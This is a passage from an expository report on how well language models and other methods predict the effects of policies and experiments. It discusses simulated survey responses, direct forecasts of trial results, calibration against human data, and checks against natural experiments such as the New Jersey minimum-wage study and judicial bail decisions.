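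Across countries, the correlation between the error in individual responses and the error in predicted effects was just 0.10. Chance variation in the trial would weaken any such correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. For GPT-4o-mini, though, only three of the ten countries with the most realistic responses were also among the ten with the most accurately predicted effects. Two smaller climate trials, in 12 and 27 countries, showed no consistent relationship.

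A developer who doesn't know the true effect may choose a prompt by its realism. Li and Ji imitated this by comparing prompts on 5,093 people from the control group. The most realistic prompt included the real answers of six similar people. In the full trial, this prompt increased the error in the predicted effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7. These errors rose even though the six people came from the same experimental condition as the person being simulated, so prompts simulating people who received the intervention included real answers from others who had received it.

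Another prompt had the model infer each person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting an answer. It reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. Its results on realism were mixed, so a developer who chose prompts by realism could easily have rejected it.

One cause of the errors is that the simulated people acted too consistently with their attitudes. In the trial, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation it was 0.39, and with the values prompt it was 0.75. An intervention that changes simulated beliefs will therefore tend to change simulated behaviour too, but in the trial, interventions' effects on belief were almost uncorrelated with their effects on action (-0.03). Scoring the realism of each outcome separately doesn't detect this problem, because it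 ignores the correlations between outcomes.

The tight link can't be the whole explanation, because the values prompt made it even tighter and still gave the most accurate predicted effects. Li and Ji also told GPT-4o-mini that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes. This reduced the error on action by 2 points for the message about scientific consensus, but increased it by 8 points for an exercise about one's future self.

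In another test, they rewrote three interventions to argue the opposite case. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action changed in no consistent direction. Li and Ji suggest that a written prompt leaves out the experience a participant has when, say, imagining the future. The models did better on interventions about social norms, which people often describe in writing.

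All three models were lightweight versions and several generations old by late 2026. Li and Ji acknowledge that larger or newer models, or models trained to simulate behaviour, might do better.

### Other simulated experiments

GPT-4, an earlier model, had produced much more encouraging results on a different task, predicting the results of survey experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate responses to each version of the survey, and used the differences between the average responses as the predicted effects. These predictions were strongly correlated with the real effects and about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Hullman, Broska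 and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, put the correlation in a 2024 version of the study at roughly 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended.

The predicted effects were systematically too large, which a correlation doesn't measure. The correlation would be perfect even if every predicted effect were three times the real one. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large trials that compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower for these effects, but comparable to those of experts' pooled predictions.

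Simulations can also find effects where there are none. Hullman and colleagues describe Cui and colleagues' study of 156 psychology and management experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. In the earlier example of screening 100 plans, 10 of which would work, a model with both rates would approve about 8 of the 10 and 75 of the other 90, which is no better than choosing at random. The rates are maximums and may come from different models, but they show why a simulation needs to be tested on failures as well as successes.

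Newer models do not reliably predict effect sizes more accurately. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 came closest to human effect sizes, while Gemma understated them and Llama greatly overstated them. All of the models got the direction of the effects right. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) found that stronger general models did worse across 15 studies. In Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of responses, the average error was 0.80 for Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, and between 1.25 and 3.90 for three frontier models.

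Part of that increase is probably due to the measure, which divides the difference in averages by the spread of answers. In one study, the frontier models gave every simulated person in a condition the same answer, and a very small spread makes even a small difference look very large. The lack of variety is still a failure of simulation, but the models weren't necessarily worse at predicting the difference in averages. Chiron, a model adapted to human behaviour, had an error of 0.22, which suggests that specialised training may help more than general ability.

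Giving a model more information about each person has had mixed results. A language-model *digital twin* imitates a particular individual. (Chetty and colleagues use the same term for their tax-record models, which are a different technique.) *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to 500 questions and compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation was 0.20. This correlation measures how well the twins distinguished one person from another on the same question, not how well they predicted treatment effects.

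Compared with profiles containing only 14 demographic facts, the detailed profiles improved that correlation but not the estimates of the average response. The twins' averages were typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human ones. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. They also cite earlier work on the same panel in which the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested.

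### Asking for the effect directly

A model can forecast an effect directly, without imitating anyone. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tried this on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. A single experiment is weak evidence, but forecasts of this one clearly improved a lot from one generation of models to the next.

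*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, November 2026) is the broadest test of current models. Economists often register a plan before they run a trial. Vivalt gave six models the plans of studies whose results first appeared in 2026, nearly all of them randomised trials, on subjects such as AI tutoring, job searches and HIV medication. Language models wrote 14,103 questions from these plans without access to the results. Of these, 1,459 from 36 papers matched a reported result closely enough to score. The six models forecast the effects and gave an 80% interval for each.

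Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after that model's reported training or knowledge cut-off. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, but most of the effects were also small. Always guessing the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The next table shows average squared errors on the same 21 papers, with each paper counting equally. The last column removes chance variation in the trial results, which was possible for 19 of the papers.

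| Forecast | Squared error | Without chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra clearly beat both simple benchmarks. Taking square roots in the last column gives a typical error of 0.12 standard deviations and a typical effect of 0.20, so the error was still about 60% as large as the effect. The biases that Bernard and colleagues found in observational studies had a standard deviation of 0.16. The figures aren't directly comparable because the trials and types of effect differ, but a forecast made without any outcome data may be about as useful as an observational study with poor records.

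A more demanding benchmark is the average result of earlier trials of the same programme. Vivalt estimated how well this average predicts results, using an older collection covering 20 types of development programme. After rescaling to allow for the larger effects in that collection, the benchmark's squared error was 0.035. Astra's squared error was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

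The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Their 80% intervals contained 75% to 83% of results for five models and 65% for GPT-5.1, the oldest. Wider intervals generally came with larger errors, so a funder could use the width to tell which forecasts to trust less. Differences among the newer models were small, and Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 could be chance, since there were only 21 papers and a few were badly forecast.

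### Published results in the training data

A model may appear to forecast a trial when it is repeating a result from its training data. This is an obvious risk with LaLonde's job training data, because many papers mention the $1,794 gain for the subset that Dehejia and Wahba used. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) tested an AI agent on a disguised version of those data in which the researchers had raised or lowered the true effect. The agent's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of change, which is good evidence that it was analysing the data, because a memorised answer would have stayed near $1,794.

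*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) uses a simpler check. The model receives a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and has to give the effect size. An answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure counts as a sign of possible contamination. But the model may simply have forecast well. This check would flag nearly half of Astra's forecasts, even though the papers came out after its cut-off.

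Testing on recent papers is safer, but results can become public before a paper does. Vivalt found early disclosures in seminar abstracts, slides and a programme report, and excluded the affected papers. The models made their forecasts without internet access and were also asked to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the study but some for the excluded papers, so asking could detect at least some leaks.

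Vivalt also removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to half of the sample, and every model still beat the average of the remaining papers. On the 16 papers whose plans contained no pilot results or other useful numbers, Astra's squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for the average of other papers. Leakage therefore seems unlikely to explain most of Astra's advantage.

Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one of them, the 2024 version of the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, compared models' predictions with human predictions on new scenarios.

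### Why the results differ

The optimistic and sceptical studies set different tasks and scored them in different ways.

| Study | Task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Simulate survey experiments | Mainly GPT-4 | Strong correlation with real effects, but sizes too large |
| Li and Ji | Simulate attitudes and actions in many countries | Three lightweight models | Twice the regressions' error on effects |
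| Peng and colleagues | Imitate particular people | Mainly GPT-4.1 | Correlation of 0.20 between people and their twins |
| Vivalt | Forecast effects from trial plans | Six models, up to GPT-6 Astra | Lower error than simple benchmarks |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure accuracy. If a simulation tripled every effect, its predictions would correlate perfectly with the true effects but have a large average error, so the first two studies could both be right, even about the same model. A forecaster who gets the sizes wrong can still pick the better option, as in the earlier example of two tutoring programmes. Overstated effects do more harm when a school must decide whether a programme is worth its cost.

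The task also matters. Many survey experiments ask people for their opinions after they read something, which a language model can imitate from text. Li and Ji's models made their largest errors when predicting action, where people had to do some work. Their trial also required separate estimates for 62 countries, whereas all 70 survey experiments were American.

The effect of using newer models is harder to judge, because Vivalt used both newer models and a different method from the other three studies in the table. Vivalt's success could come from the models, from asking for the effect directly or from the detailed plans. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have the same models both simulate and directly forecast the same unpublished trials. For now, the best evidence about models from 2026 favours direct forecasts, and the evidence that newer general models are better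 at simulation is mixed.

### Correcting a simulation with human data

Some researchers show that a language model matches people in one setting and then use it to simulate participants in a related one. Hullman and colleagues call this *heuristic* validation and argue that it cannot support firm conclusions, because even a small error can bias an estimated effect if the error is related to the intervention. In one demonstration they cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but estimates based on its labels were off by about 30%, and their 95% intervals contained the truth only about 40% of the time.

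Other researchers use simulations only to choose which ideas to test on people. This is safer, although a simulation that overstates effects will produce many false leads. The third approach, *statistical calibration*, combines a human trial with a larger number of simulated responses:

corrected effect = human effect - λ × (simulated effect for the trial's participants - simulated effect for a larger sample)

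Suppose that in a trial with 200 students, a message raises sign-ups for tutoring by 4 points. A model simulates the same 200 students and 10,000 others from the same population, and predicts an effect of 9 points for the first group and 7 for the second. The gap suggests that the students in the trial happened to make the message look better than it is, so the researcher multiplies the gap by a weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the trial's estimate. If λ is 0.5, the corrected effect is 4 - 0.5 × (9 - 7) = 3 points. The model greatly overstates the effect for both groups, but the overstatement cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. The researcher sets λ according to how informative the predictions are, and sets it to zero if the model is useless.

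Calibration makes the human estimate more precise without assuming the model is right, but the gains so far have been modest. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones increased precision by at most as much as adding 1,275 more human decisions would have. The human data needed for calibration may also be enough to answer the original question.

Technology companies have a strong reason to simulate *A/B tests*, in which a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a page. Real tests take weeks and may expose customers to a worse version. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) simulated 67 past marketing tests at Amazon. In each one, a general-purpose model played 1,000 real customers and was shown both versions. It predicted the right direction in 70% of the tests, but its errors were several times the size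 of a typical real effect. When Hut and Masoero sorted the predictions into launch, harmful and inconclusive, the predictions matched the real results 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Hut and Masoero then had the model simulate a period before each test for which the customers' real behaviour was known, and used the errors to scale down its predictions. In 16 tests this reduced the squared error, after allowing for noise in the real results, by a factor of about 77. But scaling down an exaggerated effect makes its size more realistic and does little to show which version is better. A forecast of no effect in every test might also have scored well, because most of the real effects were small, but they do not report that comparison.

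### Predicting the effect of something new

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when a corrected simulation can replace a human test. The Spotify researchers used an archive of headline tests from the website Upworthy. In 417 of the tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points, but GPT-4o-mini's predictions implied a fall of only 0.045 points, 39% of the real effect. The Amazon simulations had overstated effects, so a company can't assume that dividing every simulated effect by the same number will correct it.

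Persson and colleagues trained further models on other headline tests to convert GPT-4o-mini's predictions into realistic click rates. The two most flexible corrections gave effects of 0.079 and 0.072 points. The researchers describe this as closing the gap because the remaining difference could be chance. But the corrected estimates are only about two-thirds of the human effect, so the data don't establish that the correction fully worked.

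Replacing people in this way requires two assumptions:

- *Surrogacy* means that the model's prediction captures everything about the intervention that affects the outcome. If two headlines have the same predicted click rate, for example, it must make no further difference whether one is a question.
- *Comparability* means that the relationship between predictions and real behaviour is the same in the new test as in the old ones. If headlines with a predicted rate of 1% used to get a real rate of 2%, they must still do so.

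Past tests can show that these assumptions failed, as they did for a simple linear correction of the Upworthy predictions, but can't show that they will hold for an intervention nobody has tried. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the work, calls headlines a near-ideal case because they are short and very similar to one another. A new pricing model might affect customers in ways the old tests never measured. To check the correction in that case, a company would have to run the human test it was hoping to avoid. It may also need to recalibrate whenever the provider updates the language model.

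Direct forecasts have a similar limitation. Researchers had considered every intervention in Vivalt's sample worth studying and had described each in detail, and few had harmful effects. An AI system can propose thousands of unvetted actions, often describing each in only a sentence or two. Forecasts in Vivalt's data tended to be more accurate for longer plans, although other differences between the studies might explain this. Picking the proposal with the highest predicted effect would also risk the winner's curse.

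Vivalt also did not test whether acting on the forecasts leads to better choices. A model could score well across 21 papers by recognising which kinds of programme tend to have large effects, and still be unable to tell which of two tutoring programmes is better. Similarly, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku forecast about equally well in the simulated contact centres but chose plans of very different value. Vivalt makes a more modest case for using the forecasts, which the evidence supports. Decision-makers often have no trial to rely on, so a forecast is useful if it improves on their own guess, and researchers can concentrate new trials where the forecasts are most uncertain.

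Evidence is scarcest for predictions of how one person will respond to what an AI system does next. For example, a negotiation assistant might need to predict whether a concession or a justification is more likely to win agreement. Records of past negotiations can make concessions look more effective than they are, because people may concede when they already expect a deal. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) audited 113 works on models that predict or interact with other people or agents. In nine, the main evaluation measured a real person's response to an action chosen by the system or experimenter. Only two of those also scored a forecast of the response, and none of the 25 works on language models did so in any experiment.

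The October 2026 audit is not a representative survey of the field, and both of its positive cases were found only through a targeted search. One involved an educational game that chose tutoring actions at random. In that case, a model that better predicted learners' responses led to a policy that earned a lower reward.

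## Checking recommendations against natural experiments

Governments and companies introduce most policies without a trial. But sometimes circumstances determine almost at random who gets a policy. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*. They can use it to estimate the policy's effect, then check whether a model would have predicted that effect.

### Three designs

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change in a similar place that did not. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the rise. These are their averages for staff per restaurant, in full-time equivalents:

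| State | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | -2.16 |

Staffing rose by 0.59 jobs per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania, so the estimated effect of the minimum wage rise is about 2.8 extra jobs per restaurant. Many economists had expected losses. The calculation assumes that without the rise, staffing in New Jersey would have fallen as it did in Pennsylvania. Most of the estimated gain comes from that fall, so if it was caused by something that affected only Pennsylvania, the estimate is too high. Researchers can check whether staffing in the two states moved together in earlier years, but not whether it would have done so in the year of the rise if the minimum wage had stayed the same.

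*Regression discontinuity* uses a cutoff. If a school offers tutoring to everyone who scores below 50 on a test, students who scored 49 and 51 are nearly alike except for the offer:

effect at the cutoff = average outcome just below it - average outcome just above it

The comparison works if nothing else changes at the cutoff and nobody can move a student across it. A teacher who marks down borderline papers to get certain students a tutor would bias the comparison.

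The third design relies on *quasi-random assignment to decision-makers*. Many courts give a case to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average. Suppose strict judges jail 30% of defendants before trial and lenient judges jail 20%. Later, courts convict 52% of the first group and 50% of the second. Jailing an extra 10% of defendants added 2 points to the conviction rate, so jailing seems to raise a defendant's chance of conviction by 20 percentage points:

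effect = difference in outcomes / difference in treatment rates

Using judge assignment as a natural experiment assumes that the judge affects convictions only through the decision to jail. It also assumes that lenient judges would release everyone strict judges would release, which is false if judges disagree about who is dangerous as well as how cautious to be.

Each estimate applies to a particular group. A discontinuity gives the effect for people near the cutoff, and the comparison of judges gives it for defendants whom a strict judge would jail and a lenient one would release. Neither method shows the effect on a student who scored far from the cutoff, such as 20, or on a defendant whom every judge would jail.

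### Fixing the prediction first

A natural experiment can test a model's recommendation in four steps:

1. Record the effect that the model predicts, with an interval, before anybody estimates the real one.
2. Find a setting where circumstance imposed the policy.
3. Estimate the effect there without using the model.
4. Compare the direction, the size and the intervals.

The prediction must be made before the natural experiment's result is known, because modellers who know the result can adjust their assumptions until the model reproduces it. The prediction must also cover the same people as the natural experiment. If the experiment covers only students near a cutoff, a prediction for all students may differ from its estimate even if both are correct.

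Overlapping intervals are weak support for a model. Suppose a model predicts that tutoring raises the graduation rate by 6 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10, and a regression discontinuity gives an estimate of 1 point, with an interval from -4 to 6. The 5-point gap has a standard error of about 3.3, so it could be due to chance. But a prediction of no effect would pass the same test. And if tutoring is worth its cost only when it adds at least 3 points, the model recommends it even though the best estimate from the natural experiment is too low to justify it.

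### Mergers and school grants

Economists have long tested simulated policies against later events, especially company mergers. A competition authority usually has to approve or block a merger before it happens, so economists simulate its effect on prices. Suppose a company that raises its price loses 100 customers, 60 of them to one rival. If the company buys that rival, it still profits from those 60, so a price rise that used to lose money may become profitable. To simulate a merger, economists use past sales to estimate how customers switch between products. They then assume a rule for how firms set prices, usually that each maximises its own profit, and calculate the new prices under joint ownership.

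Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016), in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, checked a simulation of a large merger in the Swedish painkiller market against what happened to prices. Work on the simulation had begun during the merger investigation, before anyone could observe those prices. According to their 2013 draft, the simulation predicted that the merging firms would raise prices by up to 34%, mainly because they were the only competitors in the largest segment of the market. The draft reports an actual rise of 42%, or 35% relative to rivals that had not merged, while the published article reports a rise of 40%.

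The comparison with rivals is a difference-in-differences, and its obvious flaw is that the merger may have affected the rivals' prices too. Some rivals raised their prices by more than 10%, perhaps because the merged company had become less of a threat. If so, their prices don't show what would have happened without the merger, and the 35% figure understates its effect.

The simulation was less accurate about the details. It wrongly predicted a larger increase for the smaller of the merging firms and underestimated the response from rivals. An authority using it to decide whether to block the merger would still have got roughly the right answer, but it might have misled an authority deciding which brands the companies should sell.

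Merger simulation has been less accurate for other mergers. *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters 2006) compared simulated and actual prices for five US airline mergers from the 1980s and found that standard simulations were not generally accurate. Using post-merger data, Peters traced an important part of the error to the assumption about how airlines compete. That assumption is part of the simulator's structure, so varying the parameters would not have revealed the error.

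In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin checked a schooling model in a similar way, but against a randomised trial instead of a natural experiment. Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families whose children attended school, and the government had randomly chosen which villages got the grants first. Todd and Wolpin used only data from families without grants to model how parents decide whether to send their children to school or work, and whether to have more children. Like the models of Moroccan families described earlier, theirs inferred the effect of a grant from differences in children's wages. The model's predictions were close to the effects in the trial.

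Todd and Wolpin then used the model to look for a better grant. Its results favoured moving money from the lower grades, where most children already attended school, to the higher ones. This recommendation is more credible because the model had passed a test, but that test covered only the original payment schedule, and no village in the trial received the new one.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

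The best-known attempt to test an algorithm's recommendations with a natural experiment concerns bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail by predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City records to make the same prediction, and asked whether following the algorithm would have led to better decisions.

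A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the outcome of jailing is known for every defendant. But the data don't show what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released. Defendants with the same record may differ in ways that only the judge saw. If judges jailed the ones who seemed drunk or hostile in court, those defendants may be riskier than their records suggest, and an algorithm that releases them would do worse than it predicts.

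Differences between judges make it possible to avoid part of this problem. Each row of the next table, which uses invented numbers, starts with 100 similar defendants.

| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judges | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm | 20 | 80 | 11 |

For the last row, the researcher takes the 90 people whom lenient judges released, ranks them by predicted risk and imagines jailing the riskiest ten. Seven of those ten missed court, so 11 of the original 18 failures remain. Following the algorithm's ranking would jail as many people as the strict judges did and prevent three more failures. Every outcome used in the calculation is real.

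This method can test the effect of making lenient judges' decisions stricter, but it cannot show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jailed. To estimate the gains for the whole system, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes using those of released defendants with similar records. In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both figures rely on filled-in outcomes, because both policies release some people whom judges had jailed. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

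The comparison of judges also needs more than random assignment. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that pooling the decisions of many judges requires three further assumptions:

- Judges weigh the costs of jailing and release in the same way for every kind of defendant.
- All judges share the same view of those costs.
- Private information, such as what a judge notices in the courtroom, does not vary between judges.

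The example above shows why the last one matters. If lenient judges are better at spotting dangerous people, the first ten they jail are well chosen, and the algorithm then gets credit for their skill.

Rambachan therefore analysed New York's judges one at a time, with weaker assumptions. Without any assumptions, no pattern of decisions can prove a mistake, because a judge might have unusual values or excellent private information. Suppose that only a defendant's race can affect how a judge values release, and that other characteristics matter only as evidence of risk. A judge is then making a mistake if some of the people they release miss court more often than similar people they jail could have if released. The random assignment of cases puts an upper limit on how often the jailed people would have missed court.

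By this test, at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes. They responded too little to the difference between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants. Automating these judges' decisions only at the two extremes never made the simulated results worse, and improved them by up to 20% on a worst-case measure that combined missed court dates with jailing. Automating all of their decisions had mixed results, and could worsen the same measure by as much as 25%, depending on how much weight jailing received. The evidence is therefore stronger for correcting judges' clearest errors than for full automation.

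In another city, in the mid-Atlantic region, judges already received an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether the overrides helped, estimating the missing outcomes by extrapolating across judges. For example, suppose that among low-risk defendants, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 11%. If that trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 12%. The method depends on the trend continuing as expected, but judges don't have to be equally skilled.

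Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it, apparently because they used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these more skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a violent offence while on release.

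Together, the studies make it likely that algorithms predict misconduct better than most judges. They don't establish how much giving judges a score would help. That depends on how judges react to the score, and measuring it requires a trial.

### Wisconsin's dropout labels

Wisconsin's early warning system shows that a good forecast may reveal little about an intervention's effect, even with a usable natural experiment. Its scores consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating but ranked students in roughly the right order, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. The system labeled a student high-risk if the score plus a small margin, usually 0.03, was below 0.785.

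The high-risk label's estimated effect on the graduation rate was an increase of about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero. The estimated effect of labelling a student moderate rather than low risk was an increase of 2.2 points (-2.7 to 7.1). Perdomo and colleagues note that a 75% interval for the high-risk label excludes zero, which is a low standard of proof, but the data favour a benefit over harm.

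The design had little chance of showing whether the label helped students. The data cover about 215,000 students, but only 1,888 were close enough to the high-risk boundary to use. With a standard error of about 3.5 points, such a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if the effect were nearly 10 points. Even a five-point benefit would be large for a label, roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

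The result also can't show what went wrong, if anything did. Liu and colleagues report that the state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help students got. Schools may have ignored the labels, or they may have acted on them and the help didn't work. The estimate is also limited to students near the cutoff. Those just inside the high-risk group had the lowest risk in that group, and tutoring might do more or less for students far below the cutoff.

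The discontinuity also doesn't test the cheaper rule that Perdomo and colleagues propose, which chooses students by school and district. In past data, 61% of the students whom a model with individual information ranked in the riskiest 11% graduated, compared with 68% for the school-based rule. Perdomo and colleagues assume that help would do as much good in either group, but no school had used the school-based rule, so there was no cutoff at which to check this. They also acknowledge that their rule would miss struggling students in good schools.

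The individual scores had a different problem. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the system gave White students a score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that worked down the list would have helped the White students first, although both groups needed help equally.

### Language models and forty published policies

A language model can predict the effect of any policy that a user describes, so published natural experiments are a ready source of test questions. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 policies whose effects researchers had estimated with natural experiments or trials, including New Jersey's minimum wage and PROGRESA. Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers.

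He sorted the findings by whether an informed layperson would expect them. One obvious finding is that expanding public health insurance leads people to use more health care. A counter-intuitive one comes from Israeli daycare centres, where fining parents for late pickup made them late more often, apparently because they came to see the fine as a price. Ambiguous cases, such as welfare reform's effect on employment, have good arguments in both directions.

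The models were right 79.6% of the time overall, but fourteen of the questions inflated that figure. These asked whether a policy had a certain effect, and the models got 98.7% of them right. According to He's list of cases, the correct answer to all fourteen was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The other 26 questions asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly, and the models scored 69.3% on these. Accuracy hardly varied with the type of finding, at 68.2% for obvious ones, 72.9% for ambiguous ones and 69.0% for counter-intuitive ones. It varied much more between models, from 51.7% for GPT-4.1 to 94.3% for GPT-5.2.

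Prompts also made a large difference. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers to the 26 harder questions, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | All 26 questions | The 8 counter-intuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| List causes and confounders, then predict | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| Think step by step | 93.1 | 83.8 |
| Plain question | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3 | 64.7 |
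| Some analysts think the policy had no effect | 34.2 | 41.6 |

Thinking step by step added 26.7 points on obvious questions but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that the models' reasoning starts from an intuition and only partly overcomes it. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer helped little, so most errors were consistent rather than random.

Some of the errors may instead have come from misreading the questions. Each of the 26 asked what would have happened if the policy had *not* gone ahead. Fines made parents later, so the correct answer for the daycare centres is that lateness would have decreased. A model would answer "increase" if it wrongly believed fines work, but also if it knew the result and overlooked the "not". The results on the obvious questions suggest misreading, because the models got only about 70% of them right when asked plainly, even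 though intuition gives the right answer. Thinking step by step raised this to at least 96%, perhaps because it helped the models understand the question. The study did not test this explanation, but asking directly about the policy's effect would be an easy check.

The two worst prompts may also look worse than they are. None of the 26 questions had "no significant change" as its correct answer, so any prompt that encouraged this answer was bound to lower the score. The econometrician prompt often did, and it might have scored better on a set of questions that included failed policies.

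It is harder to determine whether the models were recalling the papers. He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the training data. Accuracy was unrelated to how often a study had been cited (p = 0.84), and He takes this as evidence against simple recall. But if all 40 studies are well known, the models may have seen each one many times, and further citations would make little difference. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, who did not have the answers, got only 25 or 26 of the 40 right. The models' higher score could come from better reasoning or from having read the results. Recent studies, of the kind Vivalt used to limit leakage from trials, would give a cleaner test.

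Some of the answers may also be wrong. The models did worst, at 38%, on whether laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime, which He acknowledges researchers still dispute. Even the New Jersey result is disputed. David Neumark and William Wascher used payroll records and found that employment there had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied with government data that showed little or no effect. A model that disagrees with a published estimate may therefore be right, and one that agrees may have learned the same mistake.

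Researchers have also replayed the New Jersey case with language-model agents acting as restaurant managers. In three runs with the higher minimum wage, staffing in New Jersey rose by an average of 3.1 full-time jobs relative to Pennsylvania, close to Card and Krueger's figure. But in a run without the wage rise, where the difference should have been near zero, staffing fell by 29 jobs relative to Pennsylvania, more than a typical real restaurant employed. The match in the other runs is therefore probably a coincidence. Simulated starting wages rose reliably, but the rules required managers to pay more. The case is also among the most famous in economics, so the agents' underlying model was probably trained on text describing its outcome.

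### Policies without a precedent

A natural experiment can test a policy only where somebody has already adopted it, which seriously limits its use for testing AI-generated plans. A program that searches thousands of tax schedules is likely to choose one that no government has tried. The closest precedent may be a much smaller change. For example, New Jersey raised its minimum wage by 19%, and even a perfect estimate of the effect would not show what happens if a state doubles its minimum wage.

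A model tested on one policy can sometimes predict the effects of a new one if both work in the same way. Todd and Wolpin's proposed grants differed from Mexico's only in how much they paid for each grade, so a model's success in predicting the effects of the original programme is relevant evidence. That success is not evidence for the model's advice on AI tutors, because the grant data contain no information about how children respond to them.

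Precedents are also a biased sample of policies, much as the trials in Vivalt's study were, because governments tend to adopt measures they expect to work. Of these, researchers can study only the ones where a cutoff, a border or the rotation of judges happened to create a comparison group. To test an AI system's recommendations that lack such a precedent, somebody has to create the comparison deliberately.

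## Trials of recommendations in use

A randomised trial creates the comparison deliberately and can test more than the recommended action. Suppose a model correctly identifies the students whom tutoring would help. Each student benefits only if a counsellor acts on the list, a tutor has a free hour and the student turns up. In a re-analysis or simulation, researchers have to assume how often each of these happens. A trial of the recommendation in use measures the result of the whole process, from the model's output to the student's graduation.

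What a trial can show depends on what the researchers randomise.

| What a coin flip decides | School example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the intervention | Which students get a tutor | Does tutoring work, and for whom? |
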